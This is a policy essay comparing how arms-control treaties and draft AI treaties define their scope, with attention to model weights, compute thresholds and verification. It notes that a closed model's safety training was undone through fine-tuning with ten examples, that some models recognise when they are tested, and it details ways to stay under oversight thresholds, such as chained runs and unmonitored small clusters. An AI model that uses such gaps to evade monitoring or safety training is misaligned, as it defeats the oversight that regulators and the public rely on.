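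The United States can extend its jurisdiction to model weights through the chips used to train them. Entry 4E091 did this for weights trained abroad on American hardware. National Law Review describes a narrower version in a January 2026 rule that let BIS consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. This method works only while foreign developers need American chips, and it does not cover a Chinese company that trains on Chinese hardware.

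Violations can go undetected even where the wording is broad and the jurisdiction is clear. Stealing weights is already a crime under several laws, and a broader definition of "export" would not help anyone notice the theft. Most of Part 744 depends on knowledge of a forbidden use, which a developer won't have if a distiller spreads its questions over thousands of false accounts. Broad wording can even make detection worse if the same staff must read many more harmless licence applications.

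Putting a duty on someone who can see the activity helps. A developer can compare accounts for signs of common control, and a data-centre operator can ask who owns its customer. The presumption of knowledge in the data-centre rule works this way. For research, Scher lists 28 possible measures, including protected channels for whistleblowers, resident auditors at large laboratories and interviews with staff. Most of these need inspectors, money and, for work abroad, another government's consent, so they can't be carried out just by adding a residual clause to a statute.

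### Whether restrictions push users to open models

If a government cuts off a closed model, some of its customers will download an open-weight model instead, and nobody will then monitor their requests or be able to close their accounts. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can therefore make risk harder to see instead of reducing it. For example, after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an article in Hindustan Times suggested that users might consider GLM-5.2, which was cheap, capable and outside the American government's control.

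Adoption figures are only weak evidence that export controls push users to Chinese models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But OpenRouter's customers have already chosen to shop around, and Chinese models had been gaining users for well over a year before the June order. The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models for their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance; a firm that switches to save money would have done so without any export control.

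Gomes also questions whether closed models are as safe as their defenders assume. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers undid a closed OpenAI model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. This is a fair warning about selling fine-tuning, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw the service once it learns of the problem.

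Defenders of restrictions reply that users who move to an open model usually get a weaker one. A lag of four to eight months gives software companies time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool, and AISI describes the period similarly. The Firefox test shows how companies can waste that time, since GLM-5.3 succeeded by attacking users who had not yet received a repair. Criminals also had good reason to prefer open models before June, because an unmonitored copy keeps no record for the police. Restrictions on closed models are therefore more likely to drive away honest customers than attackers.

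Switching would not necessarily free those customers from political risk. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries without their own developers, but think the hedge carries more political risk than people assume. A hospital that has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but it may not get the next version.

The displacement argument is a serious objection to an order like the one in June, which took an online service away from ordinary customers. It has little force against a rule like entry 4E091, which required a licence to send weights abroad but left online access alone. A bank in São Paulo that can still query the best closed model has much less reason to replace it.

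## How arms control treaties set their scope

An American licence rule does not bind a company that publishes model weights in Beijing, but a treaty could if China joined. Governments have written treaties on dangerous dual-use technology since the 1960s and have set their scope in very different ways. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons forbid things according to their purpose. Nuclear controls combine a broad duty with several lists, and the Arms Trade Treaty relies on closed lists for almost everything.

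### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets its scope with a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The rule avoids two problems in controlling chemicals such as phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use to make plastics. An outright ban on phosgene would have shut those factories, and a ban on filled shells alone would have let an army keep the gas in drums.

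Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, however it is made. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

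Suppose a plastics factory uses 50 tonnes of phosgene a month and keeps two tonnes on site. The phosgene is not a weapon, because its purpose is permitted and the amount fits that purpose. If inspectors found 500 tonnes in a remote store, the stockpile would probably fail the quantity test, even if the owner said it was for making plastics. The test gives inspectors something to measure when they cannot prove what a government intends.

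The convention also has three closed lists, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or their ingredients. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with considerable peaceful uses, and industry uses those in Schedule 3 most widely. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", meaning declarations and inspections, so a government cannot argue that a nerve agent is lawful because the schedules omit it.

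### The Novichok case

Former Soviet weapons scientists say their institute began developing the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents, in the 1970s. Russia denies ever researching or making them. None of the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) named the Novichok that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed.

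- 4 March 2018: the agent poisons Skripal and his daughter.
- 30 June 2018: the same agent poisons two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, later dies.
- October 2018: the United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1.
- 30 November 2018: Russia proposes five additions of its own.
- January and February 2019: the OPCW's Executive Council recommends the joint proposal and rejects the Russian one.
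- April 2019: Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals go to the conference of all members.
- 27 November 2019: the conference adopts both by consensus, after Russia has dropped one of its five groups.
- 7 June 2020: the changes enter into force, on the date given in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

On each of those dates, the general purpose criterion made it illegal to use these agents as weapons. Scheduling changed what governments had to report. A state that makes a newly listed chemical, even for research on protection, now has to declare the facility, admit inspectors and announce its planned work each year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

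The new duties did not apply to facilities that states had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where the Novichoks reportedly originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia did so before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new entries. When a reporting list is extended late, the facility that prompted the change can therefore go undeclared.

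Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the original negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting potential users to a new class of poison. The governments could leave the agents off the schedules because the general criterion already banned their use.

The two proposals also took different approaches to writing a list entry. The joint proposal described a molecular skeleton with four positions, each of which could hold a carbon chain of up to ten atoms. There are 879 such chains, leaving out those with rings. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options for each. The other two positions sit on the same nitrogen atom, where order makes no difference, so they allow 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 pairs. The number of possible molecules is

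880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11.

Russia's version of the same two families included only chains of one or two carbon atoms and covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the broad description might include substances of fairly low toxicity, which is probably true. But a weapons chemist can easily get around a narrow entry. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that another new entry named a single compound but not its close relatives, and that the schedules omitted a further Novichok family.

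In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unscheduled Novichok. The general criterion again covered it. The OPCW reported that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, which fits the missing family.

The criterion was much less help in holding anyone responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning, and Russia replied with documents that did not answer their questions. Kelle noted in 2022 that the states had not gone on to request a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking compliance. Kelle also writes that officials without training in chemistry prefer lists, because a general rule requires them to judge what an unfamiliar molecule is for.

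### A general rule with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same kind of criterion but no list. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), quotes the members' central promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

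Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention before anyone could build a virus from a published genetic sequence, but the convention covers such a virus because it extends to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reports no disputes among the parties about this definition.

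The Biological Weapons Convention has only 15 articles, and none of them creates an inspectorate. The Soviet Union was one of the states responsible for the treaty, yet it ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. The programme was plainly illegal under the existing text, so broader wording would have made no difference. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports, but nobody verifies them. Some have also used voluntary visits, including one that Georgia hosted in 2018 after Russia accused a laboratory in Tbilisi of breaking the convention.

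### Nuclear lists around a broad duty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", without listing designs. Its export rule, Article III.2, bars members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing such material.

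Exporters needed to know which equipment fitted that phrase. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how a group of states, now called the Zangger Committee, began to work this out in 1971. In 1974 it published a "trigger list", so named because exporting a listed item triggers the need for safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another, stricter group of exporting states, issued a slightly longer list in 1978. Each group has revised its guidance 14 times. Suppliers can do this without amending the treaty, because the lists only record how they have agreed to apply its general words.

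A trigger list works for items with a single use, such as a vessel built to hold a reactor core. It does not cover the machine tools and furnaces that Iraq bought in the 1980s, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a separate dual-use list in 1992. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) also contain a catch-all, under which suppliers should require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it for a nuclear explosive activity.

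The catch-all covers fewer uses than the list does. For listed items, suppliers should also refuse sales to nuclear fuel plants that are not under safeguards, and sales that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to nuclear terrorism. For unlisted items, the compulsory part covers only explosive activities, though each supplier reserves the right to apply the guidelines to "other items of significance". The guidelines are not a treaty, and members carry them out through their own laws.

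#### Declarations under the Additional Protocol

The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme also led the IAEA to ask for more information. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the text and counts 144 states with a protocol in force.

The Model Additional Protocol has two closed lists. Annex I names 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or nuclear-grade graphite, and a state must declare where they take place and on what scale. Annex II names equipment and materials whose export a state must report every quarter. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, stresses that the annexes do not control transfers. They give the IAEA a fuller picture of a country's nuclear work and let analysts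 compare one state's reported exports with another's imports.

The IAEA's access is more open-ended than these lists. Under Article 5.c, it can ask to take environmental samples at any location it specifies, including places that no annex mentions. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby place or by other means. Without a power like this, a government could hide a plant by leaving it out of its declaration.

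The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has a useful device against splitting, a weakness in some AI thresholds. A state must give notice before it exports more than one "effective kilogram" of safeguarded material, and shipments to the same country within three months count together. For plutonium, the unit is the ordinary weight. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, it is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)^2

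so one effective kilogram is 400 kilograms of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms at 20 per cent or about 1.2 kilograms at 90 per cent. The limit is a fixed number, but it tightens as the material gets closer to weapons grade. A FLOP threshold has no such adjustment for what a model can do.

#### Annexes that nobody updated

The protocol's drafters expected the technology to change. Article 16 lets the Board amend both annexes on the advice of a working group of experts, called "open-ended" because any IAEA member may join. An amendment takes effect after four months and, according to Mayhew (2023), would automatically update every protocol. This is an unusually strong amendment power. Under the standard safeguards agreement, if the Board adds a substance to the definition of nuclear material, the change binds a state only once that state accepts it.

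By 2023, nobody had formally proposed an amendment to the annexes. Annex II still reflected a suppliers' list from April 1994, although the suppliers had revised their list many times since. Mayhew identifies several technologies that the annexes miss, including electrorefiners, which can separate materials in used reactor fuel. A committee that met from 2005 to 2007 considered an update, but its members could not agree on any recommendations.

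Some omissions date from the original negotiations. States disagreed about whether to list tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted, noting that the Board could add the rest later through the simplified procedure. The procedure made it easier to postpone the argument, and Annex I still does not list tritium production.

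A power to amend a list is of little use if the members who hold it rarely agree. The suppliers' groups probably update their lists more easily than the IAEA does because they have fewer members, who share an interest in keeping their competitors under the same rules. An IAEA amendment would place new reporting duties on a much larger and more divided group.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates sales of conventional weapons. States negotiated it under a consensus rule, and Syria opposed it at the final conference in March 2013 (Small Arms Survey, 2014). Iran and North Korea also refused to agree, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* page lists 118 parties.

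The Arms Trade Treaty lists eight categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Alley writes in *Firing Blanks* that negotiators added the last category only after objections from China and others. Other articles apply some of the treaty's rules to ammunition and parts.

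The list of activities is also closed. Article 2 provides that the international trade "comprises" export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, which the treaty together calls "transfer". Alley reads this as leaving out gifts, leases, loans and barter, as well as licences that let a foreign factory make the weapons. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared when they joined that they understood the listed activities to include gifts, loans and leases.

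The word "trade" favours Alley's reading, since a gift is not usually trade. But in the ordinary sense of "export", a rifle is exported whether or not anyone pays for it. Another paragraph of Article 2 supports the Swiss reading by exempting a state that moves weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them, as an army does when it sends tanks to an exercise. The drafters would hardly have needed that exemption if the treaty covered only commercial deals. The Swiss reading is therefore better for gifts and loans, but weaker for licensed production, where only designs may cross the border.

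An AI treaty that covered the "trade" in models could produce the same dispute, because publishing weights for free is a gift and renting out access to a model is something like a lease.

New weapons cause a different problem. Alley lists surface-to-air missiles and unarmed military drones that a buyer could later arm among the treaty's omissions. For every category except small arms, national definitions must be at least as broad as the descriptions that a UN arms register used when the treaty took effect in December 2014. The treaty encourages states to cover more weapons but does not require it. Members can consider formal amendments only every three years, and an amendment binds only those that accept it. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2021) suggested regular discussions about scope, closer alignment of national control lists or a formal mechanism for updating the treaty.

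### What states forbid and what they declare

| Regime | What it forbids or restricts | What members must declare | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose | Mainly scheduled chemicals and the plants that handle them | Council decision, or the full conference if a member objects |
| Biological weapons | Any agent or toxin without a peaceful justification | Nothing of this kind in the treaty itself | No list |
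| Nuclear weapons | Any nuclear explosive for most members, and exports without safeguards | Nuclear material, plus the annexes for states with a protocol | IAEA Board for the annexes, suppliers for their own lists |
| Conventional arms | Certain transfers of listed weapons | Exports and imports in the eight categories | Formal amendment |

The chemical and nuclear regimes combine an open prohibition with mostly closed reporting duties. The prohibition is broadly worded because a government that wants a forbidden weapon will look for a substance that the ban does not name. This wording places little burden on a company that makes plastics, which knows that it is not making weapons. But if the company had to report "anything relevant", it would have to guess every year what to include, and inspectors would receive far more reports than they could read.

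The other two treaties each have only half of this arrangement. The Biological Weapons Convention has the open ban but no binding declarations against which anyone could check a suspicious laboratory. The Arms Trade Treaty has the reporting list, but without a broader rule it generally does not cover weapons outside its categories.

### When the permitted and forbidden item is the same file

The closed half of this arrangement carries over to AI fairly well. A treaty could list training runs above a FLOP threshold, data centres above a certain size and exports of advanced chips, and require governments to declare them. These activities need equipment that inspectors can visit and count. The Additional Protocol also protects trade secrets through managed access, which lets a state shield commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do their work. A laboratory could use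 a similar arrangement to keep its weights private.

The open-ended part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's scope is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a treaty banned holding a frontier model "except for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with them". A hospital and a criminal group might both hold the same open-weight model. Comparing quantities, as the convention does for chemicals, would do little to distinguish them, because one copy is enough for either of them and more copies are easy to make.

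Inspectors could measure the hardware instead. If a hospital has 1,000 staff who each use 20,000 tokens a day, it needs about 230 tokens a second on average. The 757 H100 chips in the earlier example could generate about 375,000 a second with a model of 100 billion weights, roughly 1,600 times as many. A hospital with that many chips would have to explain why it needed them. But the test fails for a cloud company, which has a plausible reason to own any number of chips. It also fails for harmful work that needs only a few chips. Epoch AI's attacks on the Firefox browser, for example, cost about $1,000 each.

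The "types" part of the test is a little more useful. A model trained to write malicious software without refusing looks more suspicious than the standard version. But security teams want such models for defence, and Anthropic supplied the less guarded Mythos 5 to trusted partners for that purpose. The treaty would have to distinguish between holders, as an export licence does, because attackers and defenders might have identical files.

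A purpose test also assumes that danger comes from the holder's intentions. This suits nerve agents, which harm people mostly when someone decides to use them. Some supporters of an AI treaty worry about a system that its developers cannot control, and those developers may have peaceful aims. A general purpose criterion would permit their project. To stop it, the treaty would need a limit on capability or training that applies regardless of purpose.

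Nuclear inspectors can detect undeclared work from uranium particles that settle on walls and soil around a plant, but copying model weights leaves no similar trace in the environment. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines partly address copying by requiring a buyer to promise that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will go into a nuclear explosive. An AI treaty could adopt that wording, though a government could not easily check the promise. The same guidelines exempt software that anyone may pass on freely, so an AI treaty that adopted them in full would leave out many open-weight models.

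An AI list would also need faster updates than any of these treaties has had. The Novichok amendment took about 20 months from the first proposal to its entry into force. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall more than fivefold in that time. Even if no member had objected, the amendment would have taken about a year because of the convention's waiting periods, and the compute needed would fall nearly threefold in a year.

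Publishing a more detailed list could be dangerous. If an entry described a newly discovered way to train a model for cyberattacks, every reader might learn the method from it. Governments had the same fear about the Novichoks. An AI treaty with a general purpose criterion could ban the method's use in deliberate attacks without listing it.

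## How draft AI treaties set their scope

Governments have yet to negotiate a treaty that limits the training of frontier models, but researchers have written full drafts of one. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, each with notes. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence but let people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

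### Open promises and numbered limits

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI". The sentence ends "as described in this Agreement", so a government could argue that only the activities in the later articles count. Without that phrase, the ban might also cover developing a faster chip or teaching a university course in machine learning.

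Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft restricts earlier steps. It defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Articles IV to IX make this term concrete, and the coalition's technical body can elaborate and modify it. The term mostly serves to trigger inquiries. For instance, credible information about a dangerous AI activity can lead to an inspection, and the draft protects whistleblowers who report one.

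The main prohibitions are in Article IV, and they are closed.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, listed techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Training the small distilled model described earlier, at 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would need the consent of both governments' inspectors. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

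The article requires approval for the middle band, but a note on it describes "reporting but not approval". MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, also includes the approval requirement. In a real treaty the clear wording of the article should prevail, though a government that wanted to train without approval would cite the note.

Article II also presumes that a developer who breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation is pursuing superintelligence: its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a weather service trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission. Its aim is plainly to forecast the weather, but the draft offers no way to rebut the presumption, whereas a company can rebut one under the EU's AI Act. The service should have applied for an exemption, which the technical body can grant for safe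 uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Treaties based on purpose are weakened by the difficulty of proving what a developer intends, and the presumption removes that difficulty. It also has serious consequences, because Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at developing superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, so a military strike on the weather service would be unlawful. But its government would have to argue that the action was disproportionate, because the presumption would already have settled the question of aim against it.

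### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (mainly its weights) by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. The definition would also cover most methods not yet invented, as long as they adjust the weights by trial and correction.

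Merging two models by averaging their weights changes the parameters but does not optimise them, so a single average is probably not a training run. Engineers usually try several mixtures and keep the best, however, and that is a search. If they test 20 mixtures of two models with 100 billion weights, and each test produces a million tokens of answers, the work takes

20 × 10^6 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

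This merge counts as a training run under the definition, but it is not subject to oversight because it uses only 1/2,500 of the computing needed to trigger it.

The draft's limits also apply to each run separately, whereas California and the EU add up all the computing behind a model. A developer could carry out 125 runs of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, each starting from the weights that the last one produced, and reach 10^24 FLOP without ever needing approval. An inspector would argue that the chain is one "computational process", and might well be upheld. The chain would be slow in any case, since the drafters estimate that 10^24 FLOP takes about two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that members may keep outside monitored sites.

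Tools built around a fixed model are a bigger omission. A company can give a finished model a web browser, a place to keep notes and a program that runs a thousand copies in parallel. The result may do far more than the bare model, but no parameter has changed, so no training run has taken place. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also expressly excludes methods that do not change the parameters, "such as prompting".

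Scher and colleagues knew about this problem. Their notes mention that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for it. The body can respond mainly by revising its limits on training, but a lower limit does not affect a model that already exists. They accepted the gap because they thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement has become dated quickly. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute advised the prime minister that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

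### Rules for chips, none for weights

Article V requires members to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in declared and monitored facilities. That is about a forty-seventh of the computing power that the US data-centre rule of November 2026 lets a provider offer Chinese customers without a licence. Article VI then governs transfers:

- Sales of AI chips between members need the technical body's approval, which it will normally give.
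- Sales of chipmaking machines between members need the agreement of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.
- Sales of either to anyone outside the coalition face a presumption of refusal.

No article of the draft regulates the transfer of model weights. A company in a member state could sell the weights of its strongest existing model to a buyer in a non-member state, or publish them. The technical body can demand copies of models trained in the middle band, and the draft prevents other members from gaining access to those models through its tests, but neither rule limits what the owner does with them. A lawyer might argue that Article VIII applies, since it forbids members to support banned research by "providing controlled tools or chips". That would require treating a model as a tool, and the draft does not define "tool".

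The omission makes some sense in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence rather than misuse of today's models. If nobody may train a much stronger model, the spread of existing weights adds little to the risk that someone builds an uncontrollable one. The drafters also considered it unfeasible to stop people using weights that developers had already published. But the reasoning fails once an existing model can do AI research, because anyone with a copy can then use it in place of a research staff. Scher's 2026 paper on verification therefore lists keeping such models from spreading as a separate measure, through better security at AI companies and rules on releasing weights. The nearest precedent the paper finds is the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

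### Restricted research

Article VIII is the most open-ended part of the draft. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. This "includes" five kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that escape monitoring, AI that does not rely on machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Because the list is illustrative, the general wording could also cover research on tools around a fixed model, even though the first example mentions only training.

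Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. But a hospital team might find a way to train its diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data. If the method also works on language models, it would be restricted for that effect even though its purpose is exempt, and the team may not find this out until somebody tries the method at scale.

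The draft also requires every member to impose penalties on its own researchers. In the United States, a criminal law that relies on words like "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" would invite a challenge for vagueness, which has defeated other residual clauses. To address this, the draft creates a Research Controls division, which sorts restricted research into work that is banned and work that scientists may do under monitoring. The division also answers scientists' questions about the boundary. The draft models this on US atomic energy law, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials release it. Researchers under that law get certainty by asking the responsible office, because reading the statute is not enough.

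### Who can change the limits, and how fast

The technical body can propose changes to definitions and thresholds, which either the United States or China can veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, its director-general can change the FLOP limits, the size of monitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research at once, far more quickly than the Novichok amendment was made. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

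An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved, so China or the United States could end an emergency limit by withholding approval. The draft does not bar the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31, though a council member that had just let it lapse would surely object.

Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the treaty itself by consensus, and its amendments bind every member. Two governments could therefore add a rule on model weights for the whole coalition. This process is quick, but it may discourage other countries from joining.

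The draft has no fixed end. The accompanying paper suggests that members might lift the restrictions after years of success in making AI systems safe and an expert consensus that the methods work, but no article contains these conditions. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement. The first agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

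Finke also observes that an accurate condition is usually hard to verify. "AI is now safe to develop" is the right test for ending a treaty, but governments would disagree about when it was met. A five-year limit is easy to check but is unrelated to safety. The same difficulty affects the rest of a treaty's scope.

### The compute cap of 2023

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), also set a ban at 10^24 FLOP, with lighter regulation starting at 10^21. But its ban differed in scope, covering the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold. This list is closed but leaves out few activities. The table applies both drafts to a model that a company trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty began.

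| What the company does with the model | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it and serves customers | Banned | Allowed, on monitored chips |
| Sends the weights abroad | Banned | Not regulated |
| Averages its weights with another model's | Banned, since it may not possess the model | Allowed, with no oversight |
| Builds tools around it | Banned | Allowed, unless the research is restricted |

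The broad list of activities closes every gap in the table, but it has a drawback that has grown each year. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could download the weights of some of these models, and a student who had one on a hard disk would have possessed a prohibited system.

A closed definition can fail because of a technical detail. The 2023 draft defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit)" operations. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading, training a frontier model might involve very few operations that count. The 2025 draft uses the higher of two counts, one converted to 16-bit operations and one that includes every operation in whatever format the developer used.

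A separate clause of the 2023 draft bans human-level AI, superintelligence "or other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems". As is usual with catch-all phrases, the listed items suggest that the last phrase covers only systems similar to them. A model that could only design viruses would be highly dangerous, but its developer could argue that the ban doesn't cover it because it is nothing like human-level AI.

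### What governments have agreed or proposed

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature. It applies to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The official commentary gives a non-exhaustive list of stages, from design and data collection to retirement. This open-ended scope easily covers training, merging models, remote access and tools built around a fixed model.

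Exceptions greatly narrow the convention's broad scope. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a frontier model that a company trains and keeps to itself may not be covered at all. The duties are general, such as adopting measures to assess and reduce risks, and each state has some choice in how it deals with private companies. Governments could accept such broad wording partly because it does not require them to stop any activity.

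The official proposals of 2026 are even less precise. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: humans can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None specifies which systems it covers, so the first, as a treaty clause, would apply even to a spam filter. Only the last relates to the transfer of models.

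The AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. These may supply some definitions but are unlikely to be binding. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The American "Carolina Principles" are another obstacle to the compact. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed them in September. The principles are non-binding and urge governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes American and Chinese participation as essential to Britain's plan.

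In the same month, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not define the thresholds, and that the group included no leaders from the United States, China, Britain or France. In November, another appeal, from Paris, committed seven companies to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

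Capability thresholds would deal with merging and added tools, because testers can examine the whole system as people use it. But Finke points out that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that works even when a developer is trying to stay below them. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results even harder to trust.

### Whether anyone could verify an open-ended duty

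Critics of open-ended terms argue that an inspector can count chips and estimate FLOP, but cannot measure whether a line of research "materially advances" towards something that does not exist. They expect governments to exploit this by claiming that their own prohibited work is permitted, or by calling a rival's work forbidden when they want a pretext.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has a general ban and no inspectorate, supports this. Finke recounts that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it, while a Russian parliamentary commission has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. But numerical limits do not prevent accusations either. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had exact limits and elaborate inspections, and Russia still suspended its participation, claiming that the United States was not complying.

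Even the closed parts of the MIRI draft would be hard to check on time. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that clusters of 1,000 chips would be found by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 not until the second year. Research is even harder to detect, because researchers can often develop a new method on fewer than eight H100s, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored.

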